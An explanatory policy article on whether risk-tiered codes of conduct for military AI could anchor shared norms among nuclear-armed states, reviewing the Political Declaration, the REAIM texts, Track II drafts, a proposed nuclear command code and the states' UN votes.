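# Codes of conduct for military AI: can risk tiers anchor shared norms among nuclear-armed states?

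## What is a code of conduct for military AI, and what would risk tiers add?

A code of conduct for military AI is a written set of voluntary, legally non-binding commitments about how states will build and use artificial intelligence in their armed forces. A government that signs up might promise to test systems before fielding them, train their operators, or reserve certain decisions for humans. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, counts at least seven international initiatives devoted to military AI, besides others that deal with AI more broadly. Some proposals also sort military uses of AI into risk tiers, which group uses that carry similar danger. All uses in a tier are subject to the same duties or prohibitions, and these are stricter in higher tiers.

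Voluntary codes have drawn attention partly because nuclear treaties are weakening. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and in May the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argue in Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work among three nuclear peers, and that governments might find it easier to cooperate on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. They accept that rapid technical change makes states reluctant to commit, but they think people overstate the problem, since armed forces adopt new technology slowly. That may be true in peacetime, but Ukraine's use of AI-enabled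 drones suggests that war can speed up adoption.

### Five kinds of instrument

Diplomats and commentators often use the names of these instruments loosely, but the instruments differ in legal force, content, and what other states can do about a breach.

| Instrument | Legal force | Typical content | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binds the states that join it | Limits, bans, sometimes inspections | Other parties have legal grounds to seek redress, suspend the treaty or leave it |
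| Political declaration | None | A shared position or broad pledge | Criticism and embarrassment |
| Code of conduct | None | A list of practices that states undertake to follow | Criticism that can cite a particular clause |
| Confidence-building measure | Usually none | A procedure, such as a notification, a hotline or an exchange of data | The rival loses a source of reassurance and may stop reciprocating |
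| Norm | None, unless states write it into law | A shared expectation, sometimes unwritten | Condemnation, or an excuse from the offender |

The Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026 produced a nearly pure example of a political declaration. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin then acknowledged that the declaration would force nobody to comply.

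In September Trump and Xi agreed on a confidence-building measure, the bilateral channel described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel lets each side ask what the other is doing before assuming the worst, but it does not restrict any weapons. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) stresses that such measures cannot replace treaties and do not address the causes of a conflict. They are hard to verify because they are voluntary, though being voluntary has at times also encouraged states to take part.

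Norms are harder to identify, because a norm consists of what states expect of one another and no signature creates it. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, whose account CIGI adopts, describe a life cycle in which a few advocates propose and frame the norm, other states follow once enough important ones have accepted it, and compliance eventually becomes habit. A code of conduct can start this process without finishing it, as can talks that yield no code. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013 without concluding a treaty, but Puscas notes that no state can now contemplate a weapon that selects its own targets without someone pointing to those debates. In November 2026 the negotiators agreed to more talks but did not settle whether future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*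 (2026) attributes this result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

### Where AI can enter nuclear forces

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces* that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, all nine are modernising these forces and investing in military AI. SIPRI's 2025 paper on escalation distinguishes three places where AI matters.

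Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the most obvious of them, comprising the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Software can help an early-warning centre tell a missile launch from a false signal, and could reroute messages around damaged or jammed links. Decision-support systems belong in NC3 as well as in ordinary military headquarters. Some organise data into a picture of the situation, some predict what an adversary will do, and others recommend a course of action.

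AI can also steer the vehicles that carry nuclear warheads. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

The widest area lies outside nuclear forces. AI that sifts satellite images and other intelligence can help a state find mobile missile launchers or submarines, which precise conventional weapons could then strike. A government that fears losing its means of retaliation this way has a reason to fire early in a crisis. The overlap between nuclear and conventional equipment adds to the danger. Russia's Iskander launcher is dual-capable, meaning it can fire nuclear or conventional warheads, and American early-warning satellites look for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If a state uses AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both purposes, it may intend only to blind a conventional force, but the victim sees an attack on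 its nuclear deterrent. SIPRI classes this as inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without anticipating the consequences. Accidental escalation, by contrast, starts from a mistaken or unauthorised act.

A code that covered only the launch decision would therefore miss much of the military AI that affects nuclear risk, but covering all of it would mean restricting a large part of modern conventional warfare, which no major power has shown any wish to do. Much of the interest in risk tiers comes from this difficulty.

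### Human in, on and out of the loop

Most military AI codes refer to a human role, usually described in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, selects a response and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts without a person supervising that action.

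An air-defence battery shows the difference. In the first arrangement, an operator authorises each shot. In the second, the battery fires at incoming objects unless the operator stops it, and the operator may have only seconds to do so. In the last, it fires at anything that matches its target profile.

Official vocabulary does not always follow these divisions. Brookings (2024), an American think tank, publishes a glossary by US experts who have met Chinese counterparts since 2019 in a Track II dialogue, where participants do not speak for their governments. The glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition expressly covers weapons that a person supervises and can override, so it takes in systems with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop.

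The shorthand also needs to specify which decision it covers, because military decisions come in chains. A president may decide whether to launch after software alone has decided that the objects on the radar are missiles. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That principle establishes who makes the last decision in the chain, but not who makes the earlier ones.

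### What a tier does

Applying the same rules to a program that plans fuel deliveries and one that decides whether to launch a nuclear missile would make little sense. If the delivery program sends trucks to the wrong depot, an officer can reroute them, but no one can correct a mistaken launch. A tiered code might require ordinary testing of the delivery program and a named person to check its results, and prohibit the launch system outright.

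Most of the cases that matter lie between these extremes. Puscas lists several failures with very different consequences: a program misroutes equipment, a drone loses its way, an image classifier mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles, and an air-defence system fires at something that was never a threat. She adds that the risk would be far greater in nuclear operations. Her drone example also shows why tiers have to be assigned to uses rather than to software. A navigation fault that is a nuisance over a training range could cause an international incident over a tense border.

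The European Union's AI Act already sets duties for civilian AI according to categories of risk, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so armed forces have no ready-made equivalent.

Risk tiers appeal to negotiators because a blanket ban on military AI is unrealistic, and a single set of duties for all of it would be either too weak for nuclear command or too burdensome for logistics. With tiers, a government could give up a few of the highest-risk uses without exposing the rest of its programme to restriction. However, states could dispute every boundary between tiers, and they may read a low-tier classification as permission.

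### Why a common line might hold without enforcement

The best-known reason for optimism is Thomas Schelling's idea of the focal point, a solution that people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. Schelling, an American economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In an informal experiment, he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon.

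He applied the idea to limits in war. The main belligerents in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. He argued that enemies could arrive at "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule that software never orders a nuclear launch has some of that simplicity, but states could not converge on a rule that puts decision-support tools in the second of four tiers until somebody wrote that boundary down. This is the best argument for a written code, and also a reason to expect the top tier to hold better than the middle ones.

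Focal points help only where both sides would rather match each other. In an invented example, a state gets 3 points if it and its rival both refrain from some use of AI, 1 if both adopt it, 0 if it refrains alone and 2 if it adopts alone. If the rival refrains with probability *p*, refraining is worth 3*p* on average and adopting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so refraining is better whenever *p* exceeds one half. A publicly stated limit could therefore be enough, even without enforcement, if it makes each side more confident that the other will refrain.

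If the value of adopting alone rises from 2 to 4, adopting is worth 1 + 3*p*. This is greater than 3*p* at every level of confidence, so no agreed line will help unless something else changes the payoffs. Which of the two situations describes a given military use is an empirical question, and rivals may answer it differently.

Even in the favourable case, low trust can cause the arrangement to fail. In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said after the Shenzhen summit that states have little incentive to restrict their own capabilities if they doubt that a competitor will do the same. Software increases that doubt because a changed setting in a targeting program, unlike an army crossing a river, is usually not visible.

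### Three tests of anchoring

To anchor shared norms, tiers would have to pass three tests: rival states put the same use of AI in the same tier, the classification changes what they build or do, and it survives a crisis or a change of government.

The Shenzhen talks show how quickly the question of classification arises. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's wording sets no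 military threshold and reads more like a proposal than a concluded agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work in practice, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major. The experts in the Track II dialogue had earlier run into the same problem, so they compiled parallel American and Chinese glossaries instead of relying on shared words.

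States could agree on every risk label without changing their behaviour. CIGI uses the term "norm signalling" for adherence that wins a government reputation, or a seat in the discussion, without any change in what it does. Pledges about the highest risk tier are especially hard to interpret. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. A promise to forgo something that nobody intended to build is weak evidence of restraint. Better evidence would be a cancelled project, a new testing requirement, or a human sign-off added to an existing procedure. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for moving from a broad political principle to operational safeguards.

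Durability is the hardest of the three to establish in advance. Puscas lists selective implementation, deception and policy reversals after a shift in domestic politics as common problems with voluntary measures. In a crisis, commanders short of time may also want to field a system before testing is finished. The understanding that Bessent described dates only from November 2026, and no war scare or new president has tested it yet.

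## What do the existing codes and declarations ask of states?

SIPRI (2025) found no framework dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives mostly concern human control over nuclear decisions. It thought states could adapt the general texts on military AI to nuclear weapons, but not easily. Governments have agreed two sets of these general texts: the American-led Political Declaration and the documents of the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Experts acting unofficially have drafted others, which tend to be more specific, perhaps because these experts will not have to carry them out.

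### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The version that states now endorse dates from November of that year. It covers the development, deployment and use of all military AI, and its core is a list of ten measures that states "should" take.

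Senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care", and anyone who uses or approves a system should understand its limits well enough to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, be tested throughout its life, and have safeguards such as a way to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. States should also formally adopt the principles, conduct legal reviews or take similar steps, reduce unintended bias, and document how they build their systems.

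The wording leaves most of the judgement to each government. Some form of the word "appropriate" qualifies six of the ten measures, and none sets a number, a deadline or a minimum standard. Under the measures, states should make their methods and data auditable, but only by their own defence personnel, so foreign governments gain no right to inspect them.

The Declaration defines its terms just as loosely. Artificial intelligence "may be understood" as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, including making predictions and generating recommendations, which is broad enough to cover both a fuel-delivery planner and a missile-warning system. The Declaration treats autonomy as a spectrum and does not specify how autonomous a system must be before a duty applies.

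The first version was firmer in places. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, the February text called on states to take "effective steps" to ensure that they would "only" use military AI consistently with international law. The November text changed "effective" to "appropriate" and dropped "only". The February text also called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. This was a substantial loss because the clause covered more than the launch decision. "Informing" could have included software that interprets warning data before a president hears of an attack.

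Besides the ten measures, endorsing states promise to publicise their commitment, release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, keep talking to each other, and refine or add measures as they see fit. The Declaration has no reporting form or timetable and creates no body to receive reports.

### The REAIM texts

The Hague summit also produced a Call to Action, which more than 60 countries backed, including the United States and China. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that the document was not legally binding and did not address weapons such as AI-guided drones. According to CIGI, critics also said that neither the Call to Action nor the Political Declaration establishes what "responsible AI" means.

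The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint describes military AI as ranging from operations, command and intelligence to training and logistics (REAIM, 2024). It also calls for human control and involvement in actions critical to nuclear use, restoring nuclear wording that the United States had dropped.

Much of the rest of the Blueprint resembles the Political Declaration. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares the two with guidelines from the United States, Britain, NATO, Singapore and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The multinational texts all require compliance with international law, and most of the seven sets address human responsibility, bias and reliability. The Declaration includes the ability to respond when a system misbehaves, for example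 by deactivating it, but Liivoja's comparison shows no counterpart in the Blueprint. The Blueprint states that AI applications should be "ethical and human-centric" but does not explain what that involves.

A government can make such a phrase specific if it wants to. Britain also has a principle of human-centricity, which is put into effect by a Ministry of Defence directive that Liivoja cites. Officials must identify everyone who interacts with an AI-enabled system or is affected by it, including civilians and the targets of military action, and then assess the impact on them. An auditor inside the ministry could check whether that assessment exists. According to Liivoja, the directive goes well beyond what the law of armed conflict requires. It shows that national rules could supply much of the precision missing from international texts. A rival would benefit only if it could see those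 rules and had some reason to believe officials followed them.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a document of 20 principles. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the document prioritizes putting responsible-AI principles into practice. Neither the United States nor China joined, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported. At the same summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, covering areas including procurement and partnerships with governments. Companies make many decisions about design, data and testing, so the guidelines could affect practice even where governments have promised little. UNIDIR was still looking for companies to help develop the guidelines.

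### What unofficial experts drafted

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, spent two years convening Chinese, American and other experts to draft a code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems. The participants were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. They hoped to set aside governments' public positions and find common limits before such systems became too widespread to restrict.

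According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, a short notice about the draft, the experts agreed that "considering restrictions" of the kind it outlines could make systems safer and reduce the likelihood of escalation. This is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to adopt the restrictions. Neither the notice nor the Centre's summary dates the draft or lists its clauses.

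The work probably took place around 2020. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described a very similar process in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), though he does not name the Centre. When he joined, American and Chinese experts were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code for autonomous weapons. The two sides talked past each other until they wrote down their definitions, and even then the Americans might render a word as "system" and the Chinese might render it as "platform".

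The American participants wanted to move from general principles to practical cases. In one role-play, an algorithm's error caused one fictional country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop the players soon recognised that, in a tense relationship, nobody would believe the death was due to an error unless the weapon's owner had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. Testing therefore also has a diplomatic use, since it gives a government evidence to show after an accident.

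Agreeing on how much safety to require was harder. The same official recalled a Chinese participant suggesting, possibly as a joke, a 75 per cent safety level. The Americans took this to mean accepting a 25 per cent risk of an accident. None of the government texts specifies anything close to a numerical safety level.

These talks moved on to testing standards and seem to have led to *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. It summarizes a white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts and lists 22 practices. Testers should use data gathered in conditions as close as possible to real operations, and should test whether a system can fail safely or return to an earlier state. States should identify and fix the hazards in a new setting before deploying a system there. Generative AI gets special attention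 because fine-tuning a model or connecting it to outside documents can introduce new problems.

The 22 practices are far more specific than the Political Declaration's call for "appropriate and rigorous testing", and an engineer could turn several of them into a test plan. But none of the 22 sets a pass mark, and a government doesn't have to adopt them just because its citizens took part in the discussions.

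The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue has since worked on confidence-building measures. It held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In one scenario, decision-support software misidentified civilian ships and raised tensions at sea. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends starting with technical risks such as bias and unreliability, sharing information about incidents, and slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to give people time to think, but it does not propose a new code.

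### A code for nuclear command

*The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026), published by the Nautilus Institute, proposes 15 rules that deal directly with NC3. Most are a single sentence followed by a longer commentary. Crawford borrows the approach from the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement on ballistic missiles, because she thinks states are unlikely to negotiate a treaty about systems they keep so secret.

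The first six rules restate existing legal obligations, including the limits on using force, the protection of civilians and the duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders. The commentary adds that each nuclear-armed state should write down, in documents that may remain classified, what it would count as an armed attack and whether it thinks it may use force against an imminent one.

The other nine are recommended practices, some of them expensive or politically awkward to adopt. At least two authorised people would have to agree to any launch, whereas in the United States the president alone can order one. Nuclear communications would run on systems separate from those of conventional forces. This would be expensive, but it would reduce the danger, described in the previous section, that an attack meant for conventional forces also hits nuclear ones. States would also keep nuclear weapons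 away from high command posts and early-warning sites, maintain secure hotlines with other nuclear-armed states, and refrain from targeting a rival's NC3 in reprisal.

Crawford acknowledges that nuclear forces must always carry out a legitimate order and never fire without one, and that these two aims can conflict. Such rules can make the conflict worse. A two-person rule, for example, makes a rogue launch less likely but adds another point where a legitimate order can fail. She does not settle how far a state should favor one aim over the other.

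Only a small part of the code concerns AI. She writes that humans should always be in the decision chain and that states should never leave the decision to launch to software. In the commentary on the two-person rule, she adds that "at present" AI should not replace either person, which leaves room to revise this position later. She illustrates the danger with the false alarm of 1983, when Soviet early-warning equipment mistook a natural phenomenon for an American attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. Under her rule, AI could still interpret warning data for an officer in Petrov's position, as long as it did not make the launch decision.

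### What an outsider could check

The table compares the texts whose provisions are specific enough to set side by side.

| | Political Declaration | REAIM Blueprint | Track II testing practices | Crawford's NC3 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All military AI | All military AI | Testing of AI-enabled weapons and related military systems | NC3, with or without AI |
| Definitions | Broad descriptions of AI and autonomy | "Human-centric" left unexplained | No threshold for "high-risk" | Each state defines terms such as "armed attack" |
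| Prohibitions | None | No outright ban, but calls for human control over nuclear use | None, but urges caution while experience is limited | AI launch decisions; reprisals against NC3 |
| Testing duties | "Appropriate and rigorous", throughout a system's life | General call for reliable and trustworthy systems | Detailed, including realistic data and checks before use in a new setting | None specific to AI |
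| Notification | Publicise commitment and release "appropriate information" | No fixed duty | Publish parts of the testing process and share lessons | Hotlines between nuclear-armed states |
| Review and amendment | Continued talks; endorsing states may refine or add measures | Further summits | Governments consider which practices could become binding | Monitoring body, but no amendment procedure |

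Outsiders cannot always tell whether a state has complied with a specific clause, and they can rarely tell with a vague one. The Declaration, for example, requires relevant personnel to exercise "appropriate care" but does not specify how much care is appropriate. If an air-defence crew shot down an airliner after accepting a program's mistaken classification, outsiders could see the wreckage and perhaps intercept the crew's radio traffic, but they could not show that anyone had breached the clause. The government could hold an inquiry, find that the crew had followed its training, and claim to have complied.

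Crawford's hotline rule is much easier to check. Officials in one capital can call the other at any hour to find out whether the secure line exists and whether anybody answers. Third countries would know less, though they could at least see whether the two governments had announced a line. These checks would not prove that the officials who answered were telling the truth, but the rule does not require that.

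Her rule on AI launch decisions is also clear, but an outsider could observe almost nothing about whether a state was following it. Confirming compliance would mean inspecting the most secret parts of a rival's nuclear forces, and doing so again after every software update. CIGI distinguishes norms about conduct that is hard to observe from norms that states could check if they set up an institution to do so. The NC3 rule belongs mainly in the first group, and Crawford's proposed monitoring body would have to rely largely on what states chose to tell it. Tightening a clause's wording may therefore reduce arguments over its meaning without making cheating easier to detect.

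### Where duties already rise with the stakes

Some of these texts already contain a rudimentary risk tier. The Declaration applies most of its measures to all military AI, then adds oversight by senior officials for "high-consequence applications". It does not define the term, and its only example is "such weapon systems", although it has not mentioned any weapon systems earlier. A government could include software that tracks a rival's missile submarines in the higher tier or leave it out, and claim to comply either way. The Declaration also does not specify how senior the officials must be, or whether they must have the power to stop a project.

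Under the Declaration, states should also monitor systems that keep learning after deployment to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. This duty depends on how the software works, so it would cover a self-learning program that schedules truck repairs but not a fixed program that identifies incoming missiles. Technical complexity and danger often go together, but tiers based on complexity will sometimes rank a less dangerous system above a more dangerous one.

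The February 2023 version in effect had a further level, because its nuclear clause singled out one class of decisions for human control. The Blueprint's nuclear wording does the same. Neither text contains a procedure for deciding which actions are "critical" to informing a nuclear decision, so states could agree that this level exists but disagree about almost everything in it except the launch order.

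The CNAS testing practices vary duties in more places. They call for particular attention to safe failure in "high-risk" autonomous weapons and to catastrophic errors in strategic command and control. They also suggest common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop indicated that a death might count, or the loss of a major asset, anything from a tank to a ship. The investigation would have to find the cause, and the asset would stay out of service until its owner had fixed the fault. This is closer to a usable threshold than anything in the government texts, but it classifies accidents after they happen, whereas a risk tier has to classify a system before its behavior is known.

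Crawford's code separates legal obligations from recommended practice rather than sorting uses by danger, since everything in it concerns nuclear weapons. Sorting by legal status can produce a very different order from sorting by danger. Training personnel in the law of armed conflict is an obligation, for example, while keeping AI out of the launch decision is only a recommendation.

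## What have the nuclear-armed states accepted and refused?

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted, in some form, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Yet none of the nine voted for a 2025 UN resolution that called for much the same thing. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against it.

In the table, a dash means a state has joined none of the pledges described below. "Not opposed" means it neither voted no nor abstained, though it may have been absent.

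| State | Pledge of human control over nuclear use | REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | UN vote on AI in NC3, 2025 | UN vote on military AI, 2025 | UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, restated 2025; also with China, 2024 | Endorsed | Against | Against | Not opposed |
| United Kingdom | 2022, restated 2025 | Endorsed | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
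| France | 2022, restated 2025 | Endorsed | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| China | With the United States, 2024 | Not endorsed | Abstained | Not opposed | Abstained |
| Russia | — | Not endorsed | Against | Against | Against |
| India | 2026 | Not endorsed | Abstained | Not opposed | Against |
| Pakistan | 2024, through the Blueprint | Endorsed | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| Israel | — | Not endorsed | Against | Against | Abstained |
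| North Korea | — | Not endorsed | Against | Against | Abstained |

### Pledges of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the earliest pledge in the table in 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) points to another promise in the same working paper, to keep procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. This second promise does not mention AI, but a government that took it seriously would have to ask whether faster warning software gives its leaders more or less time to think.

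The United States then tried to bring in more states through the Political Declaration, but dropped the human-control clause from the final version because consultations with allies suggested that AI in nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Fifty-eight states had endorsed the Declaration by November 2024, according to Su and colleagues. China was not one of them, though some reposted accounts list it as an endorser, possibly because it backed the Call to Action from the same summit in The Hague.

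The United States, the United Kingdom and France endorsed the REAIM Blueprint of September 2024, as did Pakistan. The Blueprint restored the clause on human control over nuclear weapons use. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

Two months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had been urging China and Russia to make such a commitment since at least that May. China's foreign ministry published its own account of the meeting, and Su and colleagues treat the statement as confirmation of China's position. The Lima wording is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only the decision, not the actions that inform it or carry it out. The two leaders did not explain how they would implement it.

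The 2022 pledge has survived one change of government in Washington. In October 2025, nine months after Biden left office, the Trump administration joined Britain and France in a UN statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that repeated the 2022 wording, including "informing and executing". This is some evidence of durability, since the new administration could easily have let the pledge lapse, though repeating a sentence takes a government very little effort.

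India made its pledge alone, in its statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, acknowledged there that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". According to News India Times (2026), India also said it was ready to turn its policy of no first use into a multilateral legal arrangement. Since 1998, India has sponsored a resolution on "reducing nuclear danger", which calls for taking weapons off high alert. The Assembly passed the 2025 version by 117 votes to 50, after the United States, Britain and France asked for a vote. Lower alert levels would also give officials more time to catch a false warning from an AI system.

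Russia, Israel and North Korea have not joined any of these pledges. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise about who controls them would come close to an admission.

### Why none of the nine voted for the UN version

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In the resolution, which is not legally binding, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" remain in place over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. It also urged the nuclear-armed states to publish national policies that affirm this principle, called for confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the disarmament committee's agenda for 2026.

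In their joint statement, the United States, Britain and France gave one reason for opposing the text, that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They restated their commitment to human control in the next sentence. The complaint has some merit, because better software might help a warning centre recognise a false alarm. But it seems a weak reason for voting no when the three could have abstained, as China did on similar grounds.

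A difference in scope may have mattered more, though the three governments did not make this argument. Read literally, the UN demand covers every part of NC3, including software that reroutes messages around a damaged link, while the 2022 pledge covers only actions critical to a decision. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, offers another explanation, which is that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about how states should behave. That explanation is an inference, but it fits what American diplomats said about the separate resolution on military AI.

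They also doubted the value of declarations about nuclear weapons in general. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on that year's nuclear resolutions, they argued that disarmament was suffering because of China's rapid and opaque build-up and Russia's new weapons, not because of a shortage of conferences or joint statements. Those weapons included the Poseidon torpedo, which they said Russia had tested while the committee was in session.

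According to RSIS, Russia objected to the forum, considering a General Assembly debate premature until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the matter among themselves. Those states know far more than anyone else about how their systems work, but they have no standing forum for talks on AI in NC3. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised at Shenzhen leaves out the other six nuclear-armed states. Russia's condition could therefore postpone a wider discussion indefinitely.

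Pakistan objected mainly that the resolution was too narrow. It argued that the text left out risks from AI and nuclear weapons that arise outside NC3, and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

Chinese analysts have a similar worry about conventional forces. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes their fear that American AI-enabled surveillance could expose China's land-based and sea-based nuclear forces to precision strikes. AI could also give American missile defences more accurate early warning. China would still face this problem even if every nuclear-armed state kept humans in control of launch decisions. China is working on similar capabilities. Yuan cites a study which found that Beijing had placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, aiming eventually to track American submarines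 worldwide.

Israel and North Korea voted no, and India abstained. Of the three, only India has an explanation listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

### Votes on military AI in general

The United States has been less consistent on military AI as a whole than on human control of nuclear weapons. It voted yes when the General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution about military AI in 2024. Only Russia and North Korea opposed that resolution, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the Assembly adopted a similar text by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi.

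The 2025 text required little of states. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, its main provisions were that states should work on the opportunities and challenges of military AI and that the UN should hold a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. Since the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, its opposition in 2025 probably reflects the change of administration more than anything in the text.

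In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would begin a system of centralised control over both AI and American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also argued that outside supervision was unnecessary because it had been the first country to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI. It said it would welcome discussions with other countries, but outside the UN.

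Klare connects the vote with Donald Trump's description of AI as a race for global dominance. In 2026, Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At a Security Council session that September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety.

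Russia is willing to discuss AI at the UN as long as the discussion leaves out armed forces. In November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. North Korea was a co-author. The text calls for wider access to the technology, opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise it, and expressly excludes military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

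### Votes on autonomous weapons

The nuclear-armed states split differently over autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN's disarmament committee approved a resolution that expressed concern about such weapons and asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views. India and Russia were among the five states that voted against it, while China, Israel and North Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. India opposed this mild text on conventional weapons even though it has endorsed human control over nuclear weapons.

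Russia argued that the resolution would undermine existing talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. States decide by consensus there, so any one of them can block an agreement. Support for the resolutions has hardly changed since then. The 2025 version passed the Assembly by 164 votes to 6, and 163 states backed the text in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

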